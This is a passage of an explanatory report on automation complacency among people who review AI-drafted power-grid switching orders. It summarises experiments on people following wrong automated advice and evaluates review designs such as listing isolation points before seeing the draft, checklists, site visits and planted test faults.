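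In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they considered the first evidence that complacency harms performance. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant-reliability system were substantially worse at detecting its failures.

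When monitoring was their only task, people detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

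A dispatcher who reviews orders at a quiet desk is closer to the people who only monitored and might do well, but one who reviews them between phone calls is closer to the people who were also flying. The finding on constant reliability is a concern even for a good drafting program, because if the software makes the same small share of mistakes every week, reviewers never see a bad week that would remind them to keep checking.

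The 20 minutes do not correspond to a particular number of orders, because the participants watched a display on which failures could appear at any moment, while a dispatcher reads a document and decides when to stop.

### People who check and still follow wrong advice

Manzey and colleagues studied a task closer to review, in which software proposed an answer and people had to verify it. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, they had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen worked without help, and the other 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed the fault. For some, the aid also listed the actions to take, or carried them out once the student confirmed.

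The students opened two to four readings to verify a diagnosis. For the most complex faults, they also had to operate the controls and see how the system responded. Meanwhile, they recorded carbon dioxide levels every minute and answered a signal that appeared at random. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who had no aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

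Of the 18 students who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, and seven had skipped at least one. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

The experimenters tested this explanation on 88 more students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked which readings the student had opened and how the values related to each other. The results suggest that people follow wrong advice because they check too little, look without taking in what they see, or notice the contradiction and discount it.

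If the same happens with switching orders, a log showing that the dispatcher had the station diagram open for two minutes would not prove that they had compared it with the draft. A supervisor might not be able to spot weak reviewers in advance either. While the aid was still right, the students who later missed its error spent as much time on each reading as those who caught it.

Other experiments with the same kind of simulation produced different results on how often people follow wrong advice, and why. Manzey and colleagues report that the share was 21% in one earlier experiment and 75% in another. In those experiments, most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not verified it properly, and only a minority of those who had checked everything made the error. The groups were a few dozen students each, so chance could explain some of the difference. The reason people follow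 wrong advice matters to a utility because a rule that makes reviewers open the diagram would help those who skip the check but not those who look at the diagram and miss the error.

Experience of one type of failure may not protect people against another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, and the rest were only told that failures might occur. The first group later watched for missed alarms more carefully but was no better at checking the diagnoses. A dispatcher who has once caught a draft with a missing step may likewise start counting steps but still accept the device numbers without checking them.

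The aid reduced the total number of errors, even though it made students much worse at the one fault it misdiagnosed. Students with the aid were right on nearly all of the 18 faults it diagnosed correctly, and 57% of them caught its wrong diagnosis. Overall, they were right about 98% of the time, compared with about 91% for students without an aid.

### Does more automation make it worse?

Researchers call the amount of a job that software does the degree of automation. One drafting program might only list the devices connected to Line 1. Another might write every step of the switching order, and a third might also open the remote-controlled breakers once the dispatcher confirms.

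A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how closely performance followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance when people have to take over the task by hand | −0.34 |
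| Awareness of what the system is doing | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |

The losses were greatest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Drafting a switching order involves choosing the action, since the order names each switch to operate, but listing the devices connected to Line 1 does not.

The result on taking over by hand applies when the software is unavailable and dispatchers have to write orders themselves. The awareness results are more relevant to review, because the measure included cases in which people followed wrong advice. These results were less consistent. Of 11 experiments, five showed a loss of awareness, four showed no effect and two showed a gain. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

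The evidence on wrong advice alone is also mixed. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 43% of students followed the wrong diagnosis with the simplest aid, 50% with the middle one and 36% with the most automated, but the differences were not significant. They also describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the harm was greater if the aid recommended an action than if it only reported where the ice was. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, by contrast, people checked more carefully if the system was about to act by itself. The system waited for a fixed time before acting, so people could not finish sooner by confirming quickly.

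Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection. They accept that the meta-analysis chose its studies reasonably, but doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in a complex system, because they think such systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can foresee from their parts. If they are right, a utility would learn more from watching its own dispatchers review drafts than from a correlation based mainly on studies of students.

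### Fewer faults and a higher miss rate

Reliable software can make its reviewers worse, and the two effects pull in opposite directions. The number of faulty orders that get through is

undetected faults = number of orders × share of drafts that are faulty × miss rate

Suppose that 1 draft in 100 is faulty and the reviewer misses 10% of faulty drafts. The vendor then improves the software until only 1 draft in 1,000 is faulty, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a fault, begins to miss half of the faulty drafts. These miss rates are assumptions.

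| Faulty drafts | Miss rate | Faulty drafts per 10,000 | Faulty orders that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 200 | 50% | 50 | 25 |

The software now produces a tenth as many faulty orders, but the number that reviewers miss falls only by half, from 10 to 5. A manager who assumed that reviewers would stay as careful as before would expect them to miss only 1.

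With these numbers, even a reviewer who approved everything would let through 10 faulty orders, the same as before the improvement. But if the software only halves its faults, to 1 in 200 orders, and the miss rate still rises to 50%, the number that get through rises from 10 to 25. More faulty orders get through whenever the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the fault rate falls. A utility should therefore worry most about software that reviewers trust but that is not much more accurate than the people it replaced.

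Individual reviewers see far fewer faults as the system improves. A reviewer who handles 20 orders a week sees about 1,000 a year. If 1 draft in 100 is faulty, that reviewer sees about ten faults a year and catches nine. If 1 in 1,000 is faulty, the reviewer sees about one fault a year. If reviewers miss half of these rarer faults, about 61% of reviewers would catch none in a year.

The utility would also find it hard to tell that its reviewers had become complacent. Suppose they handle 10,000 orders a year. After the improvement, they would catch about 9 faults a year if they stayed careful and about 5 if they became complacent. But a careful team would catch 5 or fewer in about 12% of years by chance. Managers who saw catches drop from 90 a year to about 5 could reasonably attribute the whole drop to better software.

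Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether reviewers are checking. If 1 draft in 1,000 is faulty, a reviewer who signs every order unread makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) addresses the same problem in tests for job candidates who may use an AI assistant. It calls the success rate of a candidate who merely passes on the AI's output the "AI floor", and recommends that testers establish it before using a question. The floor for switching orders would be so high that only faulty orders could be used to measure how well a reviewer finds errors.

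### When checking less is reasonable

Checking less is a failing only if it falls short of what the task needs. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study opened fewer readings over time, but they mainly dropped those that were useful but not essential, and still opened about 93.5% of the necessary ones. The researchers describe this as learning to check efficiently. They could distinguish it from complacency only because they had worked out beforehand which readings each diagnosis required.

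Utilities would need a similar standard for switching orders. For the repair of Line 1, a reviewer has to check the order against the diagram, finding every device it lists and confirming that no connection to the line remains closed. A dispatcher who does only this, in five minutes, may be efficient, but rereading the draft for 20 minutes without opening the diagram omits the essential check.

Reviewers also spend more time finding each fault as faults become rarer. At 30 minutes per review, the careful reviewer in the first row of the table spends about 56 hours for each fault caught. After the improvement, a reviewer who misses 50% of faults spends 1,000 hours for each one caught. It can be sensible to spend some of that time on other work.

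Signal detection theory shows how far a reasonable reviewer would go. The theory treats checking as a choice of threshold: each draft looks more or less suspicious, and the reviewer has to decide how suspicious a draft must look before holding it back. To keep total costs lowest, the reviewer should hold a draft when

likelihood ratio > (sound drafts ÷ faulty drafts) × (cost of a needless hold ÷ cost of a missed fault)

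The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a faulty draft would look as suspicious as the one under review than a sound draft would. When faults become ten times rarer, the ratio needed to justify stopping a draft becomes about ten times larger, so the reviewer should let more of the doubtful drafts pass.

The following figures assume that suspicion follows a bell curve for both sound and faulty drafts, with the two averages three standard deviations apart.

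| Cost of a missed fault, compared with a needless hold | Faulty drafts | Best miss rate | Sound drafts held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 in 100 | 7% | 7% |
| 100 times | 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 100 | 1% | 23% |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 7% |

A reviewer who weighs the consequences in the first way should let the miss rate rise from 7% to 23% as the software improves. A rising miss rate does not prove complacency, because this reviewer is as able and attentive as before. But a reviewer whose miss rate rose to the 50% assumed earlier would be missing far more faults than this weighting justifies.

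The disagreement then moves to how many times worse a missed fault is than a needless hold. A needless hold delays a crew and annoys a colleague today, and the dispatcher hears about it. A missed fault will probably cause no harm this year, and if it does, the person hurt will be someone working on the line. A dispatcher who responds sensibly to these pressures may therefore use a lower ratio than the crew would want. If a missed fault can kill, even a ratio of 1,000 may be too low, but a higher ratio would hold back many sound orders.

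The calculation also assumes the reviewer knows how often drafts are faulty. A reviewer who has caught no faults for a year cannot tell from experience whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or whether they have missed several.

### People who review the output of language models

The classic experiments used aids that displayed one of a few fixed diagnoses, whereas a language model writes whole documents. Recent research covers how well people work with these models, but little of it examines how people's checking changes over months of reliable output.

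Peh and colleagues summarise many experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but often worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A reviewer can make good output worse by rejecting or changing what was right. They also cite ChatBench, a 2025 study that found an AI's accuracy alone does not predict the accuracy of the people who use it. A utility therefore could not tell from a vendor's figure for draft accuracy how many faulty orders would get past the dispatcher.

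According to Gaube and colleagues, the figure for the software is not enough because catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the overseer can act on them effectively. As software improves, the easily visible errors may disappear first. If the drafts no longer put a disconnect before its breaker but still sometimes leave out a generator that is missing from the records, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors even if they check as carefully as before, and a utility could mistake this for complacency.

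Language models also make mistakes on orders that a reviewer might not check closely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged", because a system that does well on hard tasks can fail on easier ones. Dispatchers would naturally read a complicated order for a busy substation more carefully than a routine one. That makes sense when people prepare the orders, because they tend to make more mistakes on harder work. But a language model might get the substation order right and then write the wrong device number in a routine order of eight steps.

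The medical evidence that experience does not protect people comes mainly from other types of AI. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from a decision aid made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. Less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow the aid. In a 1998 study of pilots, however, experienced pilots more often failed to respond when the automation gave no prompt. A utility could not rely on experience to protect its senior dispatchers from these errors.

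Computer security analysts, for example, review large numbers of alerts in live operations and, increasingly, the explanations that AI systems write for those alerts. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite an industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% to be false alarms. Analysts learn which alerts are nearly always harmless and stop reading them. The one long-running study of analysts working with a language model in a live security centre found that they used it to make sense of events and gather background, but seldom to reach the final decision.

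Dispatchers in a control room could come to distrust alarms while trusting drafts, and both habits would lead them to approve orders. This could happen if the drafting software is nearly always right and the checking software raises mostly false alarms. In the earlier example of a rule checker, only about one alarm in 23 was real, a smaller share than the security teams reported.

### Workload and storms

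Complacency depends on competing tasks, so it should be worst when the control room is busiest. Storms bring more outages, calls and switching, and an outdated network model can make drafts less reliable at the same time.

Conklin and colleagues describe the same coincidence on submarines. A technician who monitors the boat's computer network has the least attention to spare in shallow, crowded water, where an intrusion would also do the most damage. They suggest estimating how busy the technician is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships. A control room could similarly count open outages and calls in progress. Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that such data are linked to the quality of review, but they have not yet tested this.

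An average miss rate hides the effect of storms. Suppose a tenth of a utility's orders come during storms, when 1 draft in 100 is faulty and reviewers miss 60% of the faults. The rest of the time, 1 draft in 1,000 is faulty and reviewers miss 30%.

| Conditions | Orders | Faulty drafts | Faulty orders that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 9,000 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Storms | 1,000 | 10 | 6 |

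Storm orders would account for about 70% of the undetected faults, so if the utility tested its reviewers only on quiet days, it would miss the conditions in which most faults get past them.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people watched more carefully when reliability varied, so dispatchers who had caught several bad drafts during a storm might read more carefully for some time afterwards. But if they learned that the software is unreliable only in storms, they might trust it even more in good weather.

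### Night shifts

In one experiment with the life-support simulation, people relied less on the diagnostic aid when they were tired. The 32 engineering students used the aid in one session during the day and in another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its one wrong diagnosis in each student's second session, which was during the day for half of them and at night for the other half.

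| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Necessary readings that students opened | 92% | 97% |
| Average time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

The researchers attribute this to the students knowing they were tired and taking more care to make up for it. The extra care took effort, so students rated the work as more demanding at night and responded more slowly to a secondary task. At night, those with the most automated aid also had more trouble going back to working without it.

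This is weak support for night-time review. The students stayed up for one unusual night, whereas a dispatcher on rotating shifts may be tired for weeks and stop noticing it. The students also had a steady series of faults to diagnose, which kept them occupied. A dispatcher reading a finished order at 5 in the morning has to stay attentive without that help. The experiment does show that tiredness and complacency are different problems, and that a well-rested dispatcher on a day shift can still approve the wrong switch.

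## Whether a review can be designed to catch more errors

In a typical review, the second person reads a finished order and signs it. A utility could ask for more, for example by having the reviewer list the isolation points before opening the draft. Researchers have tested several changes of this kind on radiologists, nurses and members of the public, but apparently none on people who review switching orders. A utility can use the results to choose what to try, but not to predict how many more errors its control room would catch.

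### Three kinds of second check

The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) describes three ways for a second person to check work on equipment.

| Kind of check | How the two people work | At disconnect 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer checking | Together; a colleague confirms the action just before it happens | The colleague agrees that this is 103 and that opening it is the next step |
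| Concurrent verification | Together; each separately confirms the device and its condition before, during and after the action | Each reads the order and the nameplate before the handle moves |
| Independent verification | Apart; the second person checks the result later | Somebody else goes to Alder afterwards and confirms that 103 is open and locked |

Concurrent verification suits actions that could cause immediate and irreversible harm, such as opening a disconnect under load. Independent verification is better at finding errors because the first person cannot influence the second, but in the switchyard the second person checks only after the switch has moved.

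A written order is different because an independent check can find the error before any switching happens. But the second person has to start from the right document. In fault (b), somebody who takes the faulty order to Alder will confirm that 203 is open, as the order says, but would find 103 closed if they took the Line 1 diagram instead.

### Working out the isolation points before seeing the draft

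The second reviewer receives the outage request and the one-line diagram, a drawing that shows each three-phase circuit as a single line. For Line 1, the reviewer follows every connection to the rest of the grid, writes down 103 and 113, and notes the factory in the middle. Software then opens the draft and compares its list with the reviewer's. In fault (b), it shows that the reviewer wrote 103 where the draft has 203.

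The automatic comparison is valuable because the reviewer doesn't have to notice the wrong number on the page. People can look at the right information without taking it in, as many of the students with the life-support aid did.

Cymek's inspection experiment supports keeping the two people's answers apart, and some evidence from nursing suggests that a second person helps. AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), a summary on a US government website, reports that double-checking helped nurses find errors more often in a simulation. One planted error was found by 7 of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check, compared with 2 of the 22 assigned to single-check. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs therefore missed it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between the groups about 7% of the time.

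Getting people to check independently is harder. A children's hospital in Sydney had a policy that described independent double-checking step by step. Observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses that required it, and the nurses independently checked only 36 (1%). For more than 90% of the doses, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check. Error rates were almost the same with and without a double-check, but too few checks were independent to tell whether independent checking works.

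*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends reserving mandatory double-checks for higher-risk situations and giving staff the time and the second person they need. Control-room software can also keep the draft closed until the reviewer has saved a list. If writing the list adds ten minutes to each of 3,488 orders a year, it takes about 580 hours. A utility could reduce that time by requiring the list only for orders that support a clearance.

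### Interfaces that ask for an answer first

Keeping the draft closed is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance of a computer's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several such designs by asking people to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. An AI system suggested answers, some of them wrong. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate when the AI was wrong.

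| Group | Chose correctly | Followed the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable |
| AI suggestion with an explanation | 8% | 64% |
| AI suggestion with a forcing design | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped, but people who never saw its suggestion did much better. This favours having the reviewer finish the list before seeing any of the draft. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the two groups with AI did about equally well, and both did better than the group without it.

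*Who Goes First?* (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of animals. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight had to record their own first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own first.

| | AI visible from the start | Own answer first |
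|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, the four-point gain could be due to chance. If both differences are real, answering first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Drafting software should be wrong far less often. If 1 draft in 100 is faulty, the same percentages would mean that reviewers who answer first catch 4 more faults per 10,000 orders but misjudge 198 more sound drafts. Answering first can still be worthwhile for switching orders, because a reviewer who wrongly questions a sound draft can usually resolve the question within minutes by checking the diagram.

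The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer took no longer overall, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. After seeing the AI's answers, they revised only 70 of their 10,560, or about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with it. A reviewer who has written down the wrong switch may be just as reluctant to change it, so when the lists differ, the two approvers should use the diagram to resolve the difference together.

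*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about violence risk.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment whose task was closest to reviewing a switching order. Its 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans for writing tasks, along with the resulting drafts. One plan was missing a step, one had a wrong step and one had irrelevant steps. Some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and a control group had no prompts.

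People who examined the assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than the control group. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging plans correctly than the control group. There is therefore little support for asking reviewers general questions about a plan. Asking for the isolation points is more specific, and software can check the answer against the draft.

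A utility should not choose between these designs by asking dispatchers which they prefer. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, participants rated the combined prompts the most helpful, though those prompts worked no better than the others. In *To Trust or to Think*, the more people liked and trusted the AI, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

### Explanations and confidence scores

A language model can attach a reason to every step, such as "open 203 to isolate Line 1 at Alder". Such explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, as Green warned. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

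Software could make checking easier by highlighting each device named in the draft on the one-line diagram, so the reviewer would see that device 203 is on Line 2. The highlighting should come from the network model, because a diagram drawn by the language model could repeat the mistake in the draft. Highlighting would not help with fault (c), because the generator is not on the diagram.

Confidence scores could direct reviewers' attention to doubtful drafts. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant that alerts grid operators in advance when its confidence in an action is low, but they report no measured effect. Scores can also encourage reviewers to skim drafts that carry no warning. Suppose 10 drafts in 10,000 are faulty and 6 of those carry a low-confidence warning. Reviewers who miss 10% of the faulty drafts with warnings and 70% of those without would let 3.4 faulty orders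 through. If they had no scores and missed 30% of all faulty drafts, they would let 3 through.

The software would also have no basis for assigning lower confidence to an order with a missing generator. A warning might be useful if it named the missing information, such as confirmation of whether the factory can generate power.

### Several plans instead of one

GridOptions, the tool in a European control room, shows operators the evidence for and against several plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say this draws on the operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, compared with giving them a single recommendation to accept or reject. They do not report how many errors it prevents.

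Alternatives make sense when a dispatcher is choosing which line to open to relieve an overload, but isolating Line 1 requires a particular set of open switches, so most alternatives would be wrong. A utility could have the language model write three drafts and show the reviewer only the steps that differ. If two drafts list 103 and one lists 203, the reviewer knows to check that step. But all three will omit the generator if they rely on the same records, and reviewers might take their agreement to mean the order is complete.

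### A checklist of the software's known failures

Hospitals have tested a checklist on a similar task, the review of radiotherapy plans generated by software. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022, *Development and validation of a checklist*) planted errors such as treatment on the wrong side of the body. Eight physicists each reviewed ten plans in their usual way and, after a two-week break, ten more with the checklist. Half of the plans in each set contained an error. The physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it.

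Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since everyone used the checklist in the second round. In a follow-up, the researchers randomly assigned physics residents to review plans with or without a checklist. Residents with the checklist found 21 of 30 errors (70%), compared with 21 of 40 (53%) for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and several people had dropped out of the checklist group. The paper also reports that residents without the checklist found an average of 2.9 errors each, which implies a total of about 23 instead of 21 and would narrow the gap.

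Most of the physicists complained about the length of the first checklist, which had 90 items. Nealon and colleagues cut it to 18 by removing items that the normal review already covered and keeping those for errors that were likely with automated planning. Participants reported no change in review time, and most took less than 30 minutes per plan with or without the checklist.

Reviewers needed knowledge as well as the checklist. One error concerned whether the radiation covered the intended area, which is hard to see without experience. All of the physicists found it with the checklist, but only 17% of the residents did.

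For switching orders, the checklist could include the device numbers that the software has mixed up before and the types of equipment that are often missing from the network model. One item should require the reviewer to state, for every customer connected to the line, how they know that the customer cannot feed power back, because a box marked "backfeed checked" would be too easy to tick without checking.

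### Dividing the review between two people

Two approvers can divide the order instead of both reading all of it. One checks worker safety, including the isolation points, locks, grounds and possible sources of backfeed. The other checks the state of the grid, including the load on Line 2, the effect of losing one more element, and other outages that day. Gaube and colleagues recommend explicit assignments like this, with clear goals for each person, but there appears to be no published test of them on switching orders.

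When two reviewers each check half of an order, only one of them looks for each fault. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of faults when responsible for the whole order, but 5% when responsible for half. The divided review would miss 5%. Two full reviews would miss 1% if the reviewers failed independently and 5.5% with high dependence between them. Dividing the work therefore makes sense only if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults or if a narrower task makes them much more accurate.

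Splitting the review between two people also takes less time than having both check everything. If each half takes 15 minutes, the two reviewers together spend no more time than one person would on a full review. A utility could have both reviewers work out the isolation points, where a mistake can kill someone, and divide the rest. A field operator could check worker safety and a dispatcher could check the state of the grid, since each knows that part best.

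### Comparing the draft with the yard

Before approval, a field operator takes the draft and the diagram to the substation, compares the nameplates and switch positions with both, and looks for equipment missing from both. On Line 1, the visit should include the factory's connection. Bonneville's field operators already make a similar inspection before they draft an order.

Evidence from radiotherapy indirectly supports combining different kinds of checks. Nealon and colleagues cite a study in which the physicist's review alone caught 63% of errors. Combined with other checks, including physician and therapist reviews and measurements of the radiation beam, it caught 97% before they affected the patient. A measurement can reveal a fault that the plan doesn't show, and a site visit could do the same for a switching order.

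Site visits take more staff time than any of the on-screen changes. If each takes two hours including travel, visits for all 3,488 orders would take about 7,000 hours, or four full-time jobs. A utility could limit them to orders that put people to work on equipment, or to sites that have changed since the last visit. Recent photographs would take less time, but somebody has to know which part of the yard to photograph. For the factory, a phone call to its electrician might be enough.

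### Training on faulty drafts

Warning reviewers about automation bias is easy but does not reliably prevent it. The students in Manzey's study received such a warning, and many still followed the wrong diagnosis. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the EU AI Act to refer to current research on the bias, which could lead vendors to do more than print a warning.

Reviewers can also practise on drafts containing mistakes the software has actually made. In Bahner's experiment, people who had experienced missed alarms were no better at catching wrong diagnoses, so the practice should probably cover every important type of failure. Ten practice orders at 30 minutes each would take five hours per dispatcher.

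Offering training material is not enough. In Nealon and colleagues' study, only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the residents reviewed all of it. The researchers planned to test future users, who would have to find every error in a set of plans before using the software on their own. Anyone who missed an error would get more training.

A short test of this kind passes many weak reviewers and fails many good ones. If passing means finding all five planted errors, a reviewer who misses 30% of errors still has a 17% chance of passing, and one who misses 10% has only a 59% chance. The test is therefore better used for practice than for deciding who may approve orders.

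### Planting faulty orders

Airports test baggage screeners during normal work by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Software then notifies the screener that the weapon was a test. A utility could mix faulty orders with real drafts and measure how often its reviewers miss them.

To estimate the rate, the utility needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

planted faults, where p is the expected miss rate and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a rate of about 10% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.05², or about 138.

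A test with about 60 faults is enough to show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss less than about 5% of faults, provided they miss none in the test. Each miss increases the number of faults needed.

| Planted faults that reviewers missed | Planted faults needed to show a miss rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

The utility should choose the number of faults before the test starts. If it keeps adding faults until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. A good team can also fail the shorter, 60-fault test by bad luck, since reviewers who miss only 2% of faults have about a 30% chance of catching all 60.

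At a unit with 3,488 orders a year, one planted faulty order for every 25 real ones would give about 140 a year. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 70 hours per approver, or 140 hours for two. Somebody would also have to write them. Among ten dispatchers, each would see only about 14, which is too few to measure one person's miss rate but enough for useful feedback.

The planted faults have to resemble the ones the software produces. If most of them put a disconnect before its breaker, reviewers may score well and still miss wrong device numbers. If the test used 35 faults of each of four types, a 10% miss rate for one type would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The utility should also record which faulty orders both approvers missed, because the second approver adds less when their misses overlap more.

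The number of errors reviewers catch is a better measure of a review than how closely they follow the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps but found or avoided a median of six of eight planted hazards, so the steps alone would have understated what they noticed.

Planted faults may also keep reviewers alert. If 1 real draft in 1,000 is faulty, the unit's reviewers see three or four real faults a year and 140 planted ones. The measured miss rate therefore applies to reviewers who regularly see faults and know they are being tested. They would probably miss more faults if the utility stopped the tests.

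### Keeping a planted order away from the equipment

A weapon in a baggage test exists only on the screen, but somebody could carry out a planted switching order. No published procedure for planting them appears to exist. A utility would need several safeguards that work separately, such as these:

1. The planted order belongs to a fictitious request with no crew, field operator or start time.
2. Reviewers open it on their normal screen, but it is stored in a test copy of the software that cannot send commands to the grid.
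3. The test copy cannot issue an order. Field operators refuse any order without a valid number from the live system, even if a dispatcher reads it out by phone.
4. When the last reviewer approves or rejects the order, the screen reveals the test and the software withdraws the order.
5. A coordinator who does not review orders keeps a list of the planted ones and confirms at the end of each shift that the software has withdrawn them all.

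Labeling a planted order as a test would not be enough to make it safe, even if only the software could read the label. Oracle's product lets a user schedule a checked order without the approval stage, so a planted order in the live system could bypass a safeguard that operates only at approval. The utility should also never plant a fault in a real order, because the faulty version could reach the crew waiting for it.

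Reviewers must treat every error they find as real. If a reviewer rejects an order and assumes the error was planted as a test, a real fault in the software or the network model may go uncorrected. The coordinator should therefore tell the reviewer immediately if a rejected order was not planted.

### The remedies applied to Line 1

A draft order for Line 1 might list 203 instead of 103 and leave out the factory's generator. The best-supported way to catch more errors like these is to have the reviewer list the isolation points before seeing the draft and use a short checklist, with planted faults to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. A site visit has less experimental support, but it is one of the few ways to find equipment missing from the records.

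A dispatcher receives the request and the diagram two days before the outage and lists 103, 113 and the factory's connection. When the draft opens, the software reports that 203 is on only one of the two lists. The dispatcher and the field operator check the diagram, agree that 203 is on Line 2, and return the draft for correction.

The generator is not on the list because the diagram shows the factory only as a customer that uses power. The next question on the checklist is how the dispatcher knows that the factory cannot feed power back. The dispatcher cannot tell from the diagram, so they look up the customer's contract. If the factory never registered the generator, it will not be in the contract either.

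The field operator therefore visits the factory's connection or calls its electrician, and learns about the generator. The corrected order adds a step to open, lock and tag a disconnect between the factory and Line 1, and both approvers review the new version. The list, the checklist and the call might add half an hour to the review, and a visit would take longer.

The utility can also test this part of the review by removing a known generator from the test copy of the network model, having the software draft an order and recording whether the reviewers ask about the customer. If they approve the order from the diagram alone, the checklist question isn't working. The crew still has to test and ground Line 1 on the day, because the electrician could be mistaken or the factory could bring in a portable generator after the call.
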